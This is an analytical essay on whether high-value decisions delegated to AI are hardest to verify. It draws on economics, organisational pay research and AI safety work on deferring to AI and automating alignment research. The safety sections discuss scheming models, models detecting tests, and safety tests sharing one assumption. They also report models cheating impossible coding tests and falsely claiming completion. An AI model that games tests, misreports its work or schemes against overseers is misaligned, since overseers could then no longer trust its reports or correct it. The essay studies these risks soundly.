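# Are the Most Valuable Decisions to Delegate to AI Also the Hardest to Verify?

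## What the claim says, and what makes a decision hard to verify

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system make a choice that a person or an organisation would otherwise have made, such as whether to approve a refund, merge a change into a program, fund a laboratory or raise a tariff. People who delegate usually want a way to find out whether the choice was good. Depending on the decision, this can take anywhere from seconds to decades, and sometimes they never find out.

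Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a decision or piece of work was good, with a known cost, delay and error rate. Many proposals for giving AI a larger role follow a checkable-first order, which delegates decisions to AI starting with those whose results people can most easily verify. Critics object that this order starts with low-value decisions. They argue that better decisions would matter most in corporate strategy, research direction and public policy, where nobody can check them in time.

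### The argument in three steps

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows.

1. Most of the value of delegating decisions to AI lies in a small share of them.
2. The decisions in that share are also the hardest to verify.
3. A checkable-first order therefore reaches them last, or never, and delivers little of the value on offer.

The middle step rests on the value-checkability link, the claim that the more valuable a decision is to delegate, the harder it tends to be to verify. Suppose an organisation makes 100 decisions, ten of which carry 80 percent of the value, and it delegates only the 50 that are easiest to check. If all ten valuable decisions fall in the harder half, the organisation captures about 11 percent of the value. If value and checkability are unrelated, it captures about 50 percent. If all ten fall in the easier half, it captures about 89 percent. Value is equally concentrated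 in all three cases, so concentration alone does not establish the critics' conclusion.

They also need an assumption about carry-over, meaning how much the skill and honesty shown on checkable tasks also appear on tasks nobody can check. If carry-over is strong, a few years of good work on software would be some evidence of how far to trust the same system on strategy, and starting with software would be a way to work up to strategy.

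### Value, stakes and price

The value of delegating is how much better the result is when the AI decides than when the human would have decided:

value of delegating = expected result if the AI decides − expected result if the human decides

The result can be measured in money or welfare, as long as one says which. The value of delegating a decision differs from its stakes, which are the gap between a good outcome and a bad one. A central bank's interest-rate decision has enormous stakes, but delegating it to an AI has no value if the AI would pick the same rate as the committee, and negative value if it would pick a worse one. An insurer that settles two million small claims a year and makes an extra 50 cents on each by delegating them gains a million dollars a year, though the stakes of each claim are low.

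*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, also lists "criticality" (a task's importance and the severity of failure) and "verifiability" (the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome) as separate characteristics of a task. Neither definition implies that more critical tasks are harder to verify, so whether they are in practice is an empirical question.

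A consultant's fee or a chief executive's salary is a price that reflects how scarce such people are and how much their employers believe in them. High pay for strategists does not show that an AI would choose better strategies, or even that the strategists improved on what would have happened without them.

The objection's two premises are awkward to hold together. The value of delegating a decision to an AI is the difference between the result with the AI and the result without it, and only one of those results ever happens. We can't measure how much an AI would have improved a decision if we can't tell whether the decision was good. The belief that the greatest gains lie in strategy and policy therefore has to rest on indirect grounds, such as the size of the stakes or the poor reputation of human judgment in those fields.

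### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
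- solutions to the same problem can be ranked from better to worse.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. When checks are fast, cheap and accurate, the model can make more attempts and learn more from each. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy similarly argues that an AI can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He expects AI to improve quickly at mathematics and code, and more slowly at creative and strategic work.

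Wei supports his law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. His evidence may therefore reflect a selection effect, in which a pattern appears only because some cases are missing. Researchers seldom see how AI performs on tests that nobody adopted.

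The law concerns which tasks AI can be trained on, and Wei does not rank tasks by their worth. If anything, the law weakens the supposed link between how valuable a decision is to delegate and how hard it is to check. If AI improves fastest where checks are easy, its advantage over people at any given moment will tend to be largest on checkable work, and the value of delegating strategy could be small or negative however high the stakes. A defender of the objection can reasonably answer that the claim is about what AI would be worth in strategy once it became good at it, but that makes it a claim about future systems.

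Wei's conditions are also stricter than a delegator needs. A company considering one large acquisition can assign a dozen people to review the decision for three months. Such a review may be a perfectly good check on that decision, even though it is nearly useless as a training signal, because a model needs thousands of graded attempts.

### Six ways to be hard to check

For someone deciding whether to delegate, "hard to verify" covers at least six difficulties, and they call for different remedies.

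Some decisions are hard to verify because checking them is expensive. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, draws on research on human-AI teams which holds that an AI teammate's value depends on the cost of verifying its work as well as on its capability. This cost is hard to avoid by checking less closely. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong, argues that a reviewer has to understand the work well enough to challenge it, and that a superficial check is meaningless. But of the things that make a decision hard to verify, expense is the one that high value does most to overcome, since a decision worth a billion dollars can justify a very expensive check. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a task counts as verifiable when checking it costs less than a budget, which the paper describes as the most anyone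 would pay for safety or as the task's economic value.

Delay is harder to reduce by spending more. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which a programmer sees in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose results take years to appear. They count the wait itself as a cost, because the person who approved the decision remains liable for any error that nobody has found yet. The psychologist Elliott Jaques used the same kind of delay to measure jobs. He defined a job's "time-span of discretion" as how long its holder can work before poor judgment would come to light. Delay is most harmful when no one can undo the decision. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a separate characteristic, and contrast drafting an email with sending it.

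Noise also makes decisions hard to verify, because good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones can turn out well. Waiting to see one outcome may therefore reveal little about the decision-maker's skill. Suppose a skilled decision-maker succeeds 60 percent of the time and an unskilled one 50 percent, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to be dealing with either. One success should raise her belief that the decision-maker is skilled from 50 percent to only about 55 percent.

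Checking more cases averages out noise but doesn't remove bias in the checker. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) reserves the term "hard-to-supervise" for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so that a hundred reviewers may all approve the same mistake. The paper distinguishes these from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. For example, few people could write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can recognize one, so the task is fuzzy without being hard to supervise.

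A decision can also be hard to verify because no one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Suppose a government subsidises battery factories, and ten years later the factories are there. Companies might have built them anyway, or built something better with the same money. A drug trial answers the equivalent question by giving the drug to some patients and withholding it from others, but there is no identical country without the subsidy to serve as the control.

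Finally, people may not agree on what would count as success. If a policy raised output and widened inequality, for example, more data will not settle whether it succeeded. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observes that an unqualified person who makes a breakthrough in machine learning or mathematics can verify it, but that this has historically been much harder in softer disciplines like economics. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, classes philosophy, futurism and some forms of political debate as "conceptual research", where experiments and formal proofs help little and people have to rely on thinking the question through. He considers humanity's record of reaching consensus in such fields much weaker than in the sciences.

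### Decisions that time settles, and decisions it does not

Waiting solves the problem of delay and, if cases accumulate, reduces the noise, but it doesn't help when there is no standard for judging the decision. So it matters a good deal whether a decision has a ground truth, the fact or outcome against which a judgment is finally scored, and whether that truth will become known within anyone's lifetime.

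Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Bowkis and colleagues rightly use it as an example of flawed expert judgment, but the question was eventually resolved, though slowly, when the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea. By contrast, we may never know whether a country was right to favour manufacturing over services, because no experiment will settle the question and the criteria themselves are in dispute.

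People often mix the two sorts together. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave three examples of tasks that are hard to verify: planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method) and writing a novel (quoted in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*). He was worried about whether AI would learn to do such things, but the examples differ in how they can be checked. Results can settle the first two, since we can see whether a spacecraft lands and other laboratories can test whether a gene-editing method works. Critics can disagree about a novel indefinitely.

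When the ground truth won't be known for a long time, people sometimes score the answer to a proxy question that resolves soon. Forecasting records work this way. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it is connected to the question it replaces.

How easy a task is to check also depends on what the checker has to hand. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, says that an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial to check with the answer key, but almost as hard to check as the problem is to solve without one. Wei says the same of test cases for code, which are tedious to write but make every later check quick. Poor work can also make a task look less checkable than it is. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, on the forum LessWrong, describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct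 that there would have been nothing to grade.

### Checking a case and checking a record

Everything so far concerns the single-case check, which verifies one decision or output. People also use a track-record check, which verifies a decision-maker by its results over many similar cases without showing whether any one decision was right. For example, patients rarely know whether a surgeon did the best thing in their own operation, but a hospital can compare her results over several hundred operations with her colleagues'.

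Carlsmith makes a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. His idea of process-focused evaluation is broader, since it includes looking inside an AI system as well as studying its behaviour.

A track record can reveal skill despite noise, but only over many decisions. Telling a chooser who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is right 50 percent of the time takes about 150 decisions with known outcomes, if we accept a 5 percent risk of crediting the unskilled chooser and want an 80 percent chance of recognising the skilled one. A lender can make 150 loans in a week, though it must wait for borrowers to repay or default. A government that sets one ten-year industrial policy at a time would need about 1,500 years.

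The table compares four decisions. Its entries are rough judgments about a typical case. A drug target is the molecule in the body that a new medicine is meant to act on.

| Decision | Stakes | Cost of checking | Delay | Noise | Agreement on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a proof | Usually small, occasionally large | Low if written for a proof-checking program, otherwise weeks of expert time | Minutes to months | Very low | Almost complete |
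| Merging a software change | Small for most changes, large in critical systems | Low for automated tests, moderate for human review | Minutes for tests, months for hidden faults | Moderate | High on whether it works, lower on design |
| Choosing a drug target | Large | Very high: laboratory work, then clinical trials | Years | High, since a drug can fail for other reasons | High |
| Setting a ten-year industrial policy | Very large | High, with no control group | A decade or more | Very high | Low |

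The work in the top two rows is easy to verify because of particular tools. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, names the proof assistant Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof, and unit tests, which run small pieces of code and compare the results with what the programmer expected. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures the theorem the mathematician had in mind, and tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. HKU even groups software design with strategy and policy as work that relies on context and judgment.

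Stakes and delay both increase down the table, as the critics would expect. But four decisions picked to span the range are not evidence of a general pattern, and a decision's stakes are not the same as the value of delegating it. The choice of a drug target is slow and very expensive to check, but nearly everyone agrees on what success would be, so a company with enough money and patience can eventually find out from trials in patients whether it chose well. A government may have plenty of both and still not know whether its industrial policy was a good one. The objection to delegating the most checkable decisions first is much stronger if the most valuable decisions are like industrial policy.

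## The economic case that value rises as checking gets harder

Economists have reason to expect that many of the most valuable decisions are hard to check. When a technology makes one kind of work cheap, the work it cannot do becomes the bottleneck, and the price of that work rises. If AI makes checkable work cheap, then better decisions in strategy or policy, which are hard to check, should become more valuable. Catalini and colleagues develop this argument in the most detail. Older research on pay seems to support it, since jobs in which mistakes take a long time to discover tend to pay well.

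### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini's model gives every task in an economy two costs. The first is what it costs an AI system to do the task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Complexity here means roughly how many variables matter and how hard they are to measure. Knowledge includes published research and firms' private data. As computing power and knowledge grow, the cost of automating each task falls.

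The second is what it costs a person to find out whether the AI did the task well:

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

Experience lowers the cost of verification because a seasoned expert can often predict how a decision will turn out. If an expert costs $200,000 a year and has an experience score of 10, verifying a task costs $20,000 when its results appear after one year and $200,000 when they appear after ten.

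AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage, and people can afford to check it when checking costs less than a budget. The "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 70 for less than a person's wage, people can afford to check 40, and 30 meet both conditions. The tasks then fall into four zones:

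| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 30 | Predicting how a protein folds |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 40 | An AI-written corporate strategy |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 10 | Repairing an old roof |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 20 | Founding a company in an untried market |

Of the 100 tasks, 40 are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The measurability gap is only 30 percentage points because it subtracts the ten tasks that people can check but AI can't yet do cheaply. The paper acknowledges this and uses the gap as an approximate gauge of risk.

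Catalini and colleagues give business strategy as an example of a task that is expensive to automate at first because it is complex. As computing power grows, such tasks become cheap to automate but remain slow to verify. They warn that bad strategic work is easy to mistake for good. An AI could produce persuasive arguments and healthy quarterly figures for years before anyone discovered the damage.

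### What the model assumes and what it derives

The paper proves four propositions. As computing power grows without limit, AI becomes able to do every task cheaply, while human experience continues to limit what people can check. Automation also erodes that experience, because people acquire it by doing routine work. In the model, experience settles at

(time spent on routine work + time spent on simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

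If people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth of their experience fades each year, their experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to a tenth of their time and nobody arranges any practice, it settles at 1, and every check costs five times as much at the same wage. According to the remaining propositions, more human oversight keeps AI systems closer to what people want, and stricter liability, better training and better monitoring tools all widen the range of tasks people can afford to check.

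These results follow from the equations, but the paper assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that computing power lowers the cost of automating every task, including strategy, and that checking is expensive because of delay. It also holds the expert's wage fixed. In an extension where the wage rises faster than experience, the same formula makes each check more expensive when the expert is more experienced. This reverses the effect that the argument about lost practice depends on.

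A task's value enters the condition for checking it only through the budget. The formal model gives every task the same budget. If that budget is $50,000, the one-year task above is affordable to check and the ten-year task is not. But the paper also allows the budget to equal the task's economic value. In that case, a ten-year strategy worth $100 million is worth checking, since its value is 500 times the $200,000 cost of the check, while a one-year task worth $15,000 doesn't justify a $20,000 check.

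If budgets rise in proportion to value, the model links higher value to harder checking only if delay rises faster than value, so that a decision worth ten times as much takes more than ten times as long to judge. Catalini and colleagues neither assume this nor show it. Their discussion of experts points partly the other way, since they expect firms to hire expert checkers where failure is costly and somebody has to pay for it, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

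They reply that some tasks lie in a "structural blind spot" where no budget is large enough, because the outcome is too distant or too uncertain. I think this is plausible for something like industrial policy, but it adds to the formula, which gives any finite delay a finite cost.

The formula also leaves out the delay in checking, which helps the critics' case. The $200,000 pays an expert to answer for the strategy over ten years, but the company still has to wait ten years to learn how it turned out. Critics can therefore still say that valuable decisions take too long to check, though they can't use the model to show that checking costs too much.

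### Why rents move to what people cannot measure

An economic rent is the part of a payment above what it would take to keep the recipient doing the work. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push the price of measurable work down towards the cost of computing, while rents go to whatever remains scarce. The reason lies in how their model combines the two kinds of work:

effective labour = (unmeasured capacity)^(1−α) × (measurable capacity)^α

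People and AI whose work people can verify both supply measurable capacity, but only people supply unmeasured capacity, through direction and judgment. The parameter α sets how much each kind of capacity matters.

Suppose α is one half, the economy starts with one unit each of measurable and unmeasured work, and AI then raises measurable work to 100 units. Effective labour rises from 1 to 10, the marginal contribution of unmeasured work rises tenfold, and that of measurable work falls by 90 percent. If pay follows marginal contribution, people whose judgment is scarce earn ten times as much per hour. I think this is the best economic argument for the critics.

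However, it does not show that rents move to unmeasured work in the form of a growing share of total income. The production function fixes that share at half, both before and after the change. For the share to grow, the two kinds of work would have to be harder to substitute for each other than the function allows. The paper only sketches its account of rents and leaves the full treatment to a later version.

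The example also shows that rent differs from the value of delegating. All of the increase from 1 to 10 came from giving measurable work to AI. Someone who looked only at wages would see the largest rise in work that AI wasn't doing, and might conclude that the gains came from that work.

The model also can't show that delegating unverifiable decisions would be valuable, because it assumes that only verified AI labour adds to output. In the model, unverified AI labour adds nothing, even if the AI is highly capable and does exactly what people want. If the AI doesn't do what people want, its labour uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested.

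The practical advice is therefore close to delegating checkable tasks first. In *Seeing real value from AI*, a summary for MIT's business school, Murray reports that companies should expand automation only as fast as they can trust it.

Critics could drop that restriction and suppose that AI can supply judgment as good as a person's, though people can't easily check whether it does. With one unit of unmeasured capacity and 100 of measurable capacity, another unit of judgment would then add about 4.1 to effective labour, roughly 80 times the 0.05 or so added by another unit of measurable work.

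Some of the rents that Catalini and colleagues predict come from work nobody should want to delegate. They expect people to pay a premium for live theatre and hand-knitted scarves because a person made them, and the premium on the scarves would disappear if an AI did the knitting. They also expect large rents for firms that can verify AI's work and insure customers against its failures, and those firms earn their money by making decisions easier to check.

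### Time-span and pay in human organisations

Jaques developed the time-span of discretion at Glacier Metals, a British manufacturer with repeated disputes over pay differences. He believed that the real burden of a job was the judgment it required, and that the time it took to discover poor judgment was a good measure of that burden.

*Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) retells an example of a clerk who checks invoices. An analyst questions the clerk's manager and learns that he expects 30 to 35 invoices a day. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day will be only 10 to 20 invoices behind after two working weeks. The manager may need another week or two to be certain that something is wrong, so the analyst puts the time-span at four working weeks. When someone has several tasks running at once, the longest one sets the time-span for the whole job.

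Time-spans increase with seniority, and some researchers have found that they correlate very strongly with rank and pay. A doctoral researcher who measured jobs at two workplaces reported in 1971 that time-span correlated at 0.93 with the ranking of roles and at 0.96 with actual pay. Richardson (1971), in *Fair Pay and Work*, found a direct relationship at Honeywell between time-span and "felt-fair pay", the pay employees consider fair for a job. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, found that the amount of work, in Jaques's sense, predicted actual pay among 152 public employees in two samples.

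These results come from a handful of workplaces, and the correlation between time-span and pay is hard to interpret because time-span also correlates with rank. Organisations give their longest projects to senior people and also pay them more, so pay and time-span would rise together even if the delay in discovering mistakes had no effect on pay.

Laner and colleagues tried the method for about 18 months in several industrial plants around San Francisco. One of their main complaints was that it relied on the longest task. Jaques had described a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all in planning and development. In the manager's main work of running the plant, Laner and colleagues found no task longer than 18 months. An interviewer who missed all the planning and development work would measure a time-span of 18 months instead of five years, which is 70 percent too low.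 The manager's salary also pays for everything he does, so the correlation between his salary and the length of his longest task doesn't show that he is most valuable in that task.

Jaques originally measured time-span by the point at which poor judgment would come to a manager's attention. He later used the date by which the manager expected the task to be finished, which was easier to establish but isn't the same thing. This later method also doesn't account for inspections during a task, so the head of a five-year construction project could have a time-span of five years even if engineers inspected the work every month. Pay that rises with this version of time-span may reflect the length of people's projects more than the difficulty of checking them.

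The method worked worst for wage earners. Different analysts got different results for the same jobs, and workers whose jobs had the same time-span disagreed widely about fair pay. Laner and colleagues inferred that people also expect pay to reflect things like effort, qualifications and ingenuity. They called the evidence linking time-span to fair pay meagre.

They still called time-span a valuable tool for analysing organisations, and the only method yet devised for comparing responsibility on a single scale all the way to the top of a hierarchy. They put its error at around 20 percent in either direction, provided the analyst could identify the tasks properly. But they expected further progress to come from measuring other aspects of responsibility.

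One candidate is Grossman's proposal to add up the resources a subordinate can commit before a manager checks whether they are being used well. This accounts for stakes as well as delay. A manager who controls $50 million for a year has the same time-span as one who controls $1 million for a year, but few people would be surprised if the first earned more. If pay follows resources, the correlation between pay and time-span could arise largely because organisations let senior people control more money for longer.

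### When rewards follow what people can measure

A different economic argument concerns incentives. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why so many employees receive fixed wages even where employers have good, objective measures of output. It argues that most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure some of them better than others. If employers strongly reward the tasks they can measure well, employees put less effort into the rest.

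Suppose a support engineer has 40 hours a week to divide between closing customers' tickets, which her employer counts, and finding the causes of recurring faults, which it doesn't. Let the value of her week be

$100 × √(hours on tickets × hours on causes)

On a fixed wage she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she splits it evenly, as her manager asks, and her week is worth $2,000. The company then adds a bonus for each ticket, and she moves to 36 hours on tickets and 4 on causes. Her time on tickets rises by 80 percent, but the value of her week falls to $1,200. The company would do better to drop the bonus, even though it can measure tickets perfectly.

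A critic could object that delegating checkable tasks first acts like the ticket bonus. If customers buy AI mainly for tasks they can check, developers will put their effort into those tasks and neglect strategy and policy. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't require the unmeasured work to be worth more. In the ticket example, the two tasks matter equally, and the damage comes from doing too little of one of them.

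The argument can also support delegating checkable tasks first. In designing jobs, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are hard to measure, so that an employer can reward the first strongly without drawing anyone away from the second. Giving the tickets to an AI has a similar effect, because the engineer can then spend all 40 hours on the causes of faults and no bonus draws her away from them. This works only if the tasks are separable. If closing tickets is how she notices that a fault keeps recurring, she may become worse at the work she has kept.

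### Pay, rent and the gain from delegating

Pay partly reflects scarcity and reputation, so high pay for hard-to-check work doesn't by itself show that AI could improve the decisions involved, or that the most valuable decisions to delegate are the hardest to check. Firms may also set executive salaries high as a prize for the managers competing to reach the top. And because automated jobs disappear from the payroll, the jobs that remain may look valuable and hard to check partly because of this selection.

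Trust is an especially awkward explanation for high pay, because it links pay directly to how hard the work is to check. A company that can't tell whether its purchasing manager takes bribes may pay her more than the market rate, so that she has something to lose if she is caught. Her pay is then high because her work is hard to check, even if her decisions are worth no more than those of a colleague whose work is easy to check. An AI wouldn't need the extra salary, but the company would still need another reason to trust it.

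Pay, rent and value can differ. For example, a head of strategy might earn $2 million a year when her best alternative job would pay $500,000, so her rent is $1.5 million a year. Her decisions might add $10 million a year to profits compared with those of the next-best candidate.

Suppose an employee earns $2 million a year and contributes $10 million to profits before her pay. Replacing her with an AI that made equally good decisions would save the company her salary, less the cost of the AI. If the AI achieved only 80 percent of her contribution, the company would lose $2 million in profits, which would cancel the saving. If the AI doubled her contribution, the company would gain $10 million in addition to saving her salary. Her salary is the same in all three cases, so the company can't use it to predict which one to expect.

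The answer also depends on whose gain we count. When an equally good AI replaces her, $1.5 million of the company's saving is income she loses. If her alternative salary reflects what she would produce elsewhere, society gains about $500,000 from her new work, a quarter of what her old salary might suggest, less the cost of running the AI. Even if we knew the exact gain from one job like hers, we would not know where most of the value lies, since that also depends on how many routine decisions AI could each improve slightly.

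## The case from AI safety research

Some AI safety researchers also argue, without relying on pay or scarcity, that the most important decisions are the hardest to check. They expect AI systems to do much of the work of making later AI systems safe. They consider parts of that work indispensable and doubt that people could check those parts in time.

### Deferring where feedback is poor

Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all of the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks people who refuse to defer will find it increasingly hard to compete as AI improves.

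Deferring to AI systems can go well only if they aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also judge well where feedback is poor or absent. For example, nobody deciding when it is safe to build a more capable system can try both answers and compare the results. Greenblatt expects AI companies to get their systems to follow instructions on short, easily verified tasks, because they have commercial reasons to do so. He expects the remaining problems to show up in long, messy work that people can't check.

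Safety research gives critics of delegating the most checkable work first an argument that holds even if valuable decisions aren't generally harder to check. If AI does 95 percent of the safety work flawlessly but then wrongly judges a dangerous successor to be safe, that work may be worth very little, because its value depends on a judgment that nobody can check.

Greenblatt distinguishes full from partial deference. Under full deference, people trust AI with everything and keep no control over it, so they would be in trouble if it turned out to be seeking power for itself. Under partial deference, they might rely on AI in some fields where its work is hard to check, do the work themselves in others, and keep safeguards against some kinds of misbehaviour. They can also defer one task at a time, which Greenblatt thinks will probably be important well before anyone defers fully.

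Partial deference can closely resemble delegating the most checkable decisions first. If AI were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later system was ready to make them. Greenblatt accepts this as a temporary measure, but the AI would have to wait for people to decide, and he thinks human labour could quickly become uncompetitive.

A trial run would be of limited help, because in some fields checking work takes nearly as long as doing it. Suppose an AI works 50 times as fast as people, and its developers plan to let it work on its own for ten weeks. A two-week trial would produce about two years' worth of human work. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, reviewers would need about a year to find out whether the AI passed.

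As partial remedies, Greenblatt suggests that developers could test AI in fields that people understand better, or ask it to reproduce unpublished research from safety organisations. He thinks strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples. He calls deferring in a rush hugely risky, but tentatively estimates that AIs that start out good enough would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, given a lead of about a month over rivals. That estimate does not address how anyone would know that the AIs had started out good enough.

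### From crisp tasks to an overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming to sabotage the research. They imagine a sequence of AI agents, each helping people to make the next one safe. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy that agent and it starts work on its own successor.

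The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers put the risk of scheming at 1 percent for each of 100 agents, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. Nobody will have 100 such agents to count, so people have to judge the estimate mainly by the reasoning behind it.

Some of that reasoning relies on crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Other tasks are fuzzy, such as deciding what a research paper implies. Many fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, so even careful reviewers may approve mistakes.

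Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has many hard-to-verify tasks because developers can't safely test what matters most, which is whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe if it could. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the AI. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the behaviour of the system the developers plan to deploy. Even tasks that look clear-cut involve some judgment. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for.

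A single piece of research can introduce errors. When developers train an agent on human approval, they reward whatever reviewers approve of, including mistakes the reviewers don't notice, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones people are worst at catching. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

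Current systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The evaluators could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they might have no such knowledge about a fuzzy research task.

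Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find, partly because AI can produce more research than people have time to review carefully. This is plausible, but they support it mainly with argument. A direct test would compare how many errors reviewers miss in human and AI research of similar difficulty.

### Five tests with one shared assumption

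The assessment can also be wrong even when every piece of research behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide some evidence that an agent is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

A smaller example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose developers initially think a new model is equally likely to be scheming or safe, and it passes all five of their tests. A safe model would always pass, while a scheming model would pass any one test 25 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all five with probability 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The developers conclude that the risk of scheming is about 0.1 percent.

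But suppose all five tests assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and there is a 10 percent chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes everything. If it is true, a scheming model passes each test one time in six. Its chance of passing any one test is still 25 percent, so the developers have described each test correctly. Its chance of passing all five is

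0.1 + 0.9 × (1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.1001

The probability that the model is scheming is then 0.1001 ÷ (1 + 0.1001), or about 9.1 percent, roughly 90 times the developers' estimate.

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests were independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | About one in a trillion | 9.1% |

More tests of the same kind would never bring the risk below 9 percent. One more test that was equally good but didn't depend on the assumption would bring it down to about 2.4 percent. The developers would do better to look for that test than to repeat the others, but first they have to notice that the others all depend on the same assumption.

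Combining evidence from different papers may be difficult because the papers can be linked. A shared technique is easy to spot, but AI agents also share training data and internal parameters, and human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

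### Why trial and error is unsafe here

In most fields, researchers can afford to miss some errors because a later experiment or a failure in practice will reveal them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on catching errors this way. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where a bad idea may ruin a training run but the team can try again.

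The argument depends on how much harm the system could do. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and that researchers can test their methods on models less capable than people, where the risk is low. Trial and error therefore still works for much of today's research. They doubt that methods tested this way will keep working on systems more capable than people. An assumption that held for one generation of models can also fail for the next. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, for instance, every earlier paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

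Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that good performance carries over to harder ones, or they could break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. AI debate is an example of the second approach. Two AIs argue about a claim until a person has to settle only one point on which it depends. But a safety assessment consists of many uncertain judgments that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them.

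One proposal is to study the problem using research that was finished after an agent's training data ends. The results of those projects are already known, so they can serve as practice cases with a ground truth. Researchers can use them to test whether an agent tends to count the same evidence twice, though not whether the next system is safe.

### Starting with the checkable part of safety research

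Carlsmith is more hopeful about working up from what people can check. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but experiments and mathematics can help answer them. Those tools give little help in evaluating conceptual research, such as philosophy. The categories have little to do with how original an idea is. Carlsmith doesn't class relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because people could test it.

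He considers much alignment research normal science. For example, one team found that training a model on insecure code made it behave badly in other ways, and other researchers can repeat that experiment. But he considers overall strategies conceptual, and safety cases at least partly conceptual.

He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. Researchers could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a person who doesn't know the answer chooses correctly. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. They could also hide recent results in string theory from an AI and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with its help.

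This order puts checkable work first within safety research, and it gives the experimental work a value beyond its own results. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances. In his view, evaluation methods only have to be good enough to draw out work of that standard, which is a lower bar than knowing the truth. A commenter on his essay asked why a better understanding of AI behaviour would help anyone judge whether an untestable idea was good. It wouldn't help directly, but it could give people more reason to trust the AI's opinion of the idea, though only if the AI behaves the same way where nobody can check.

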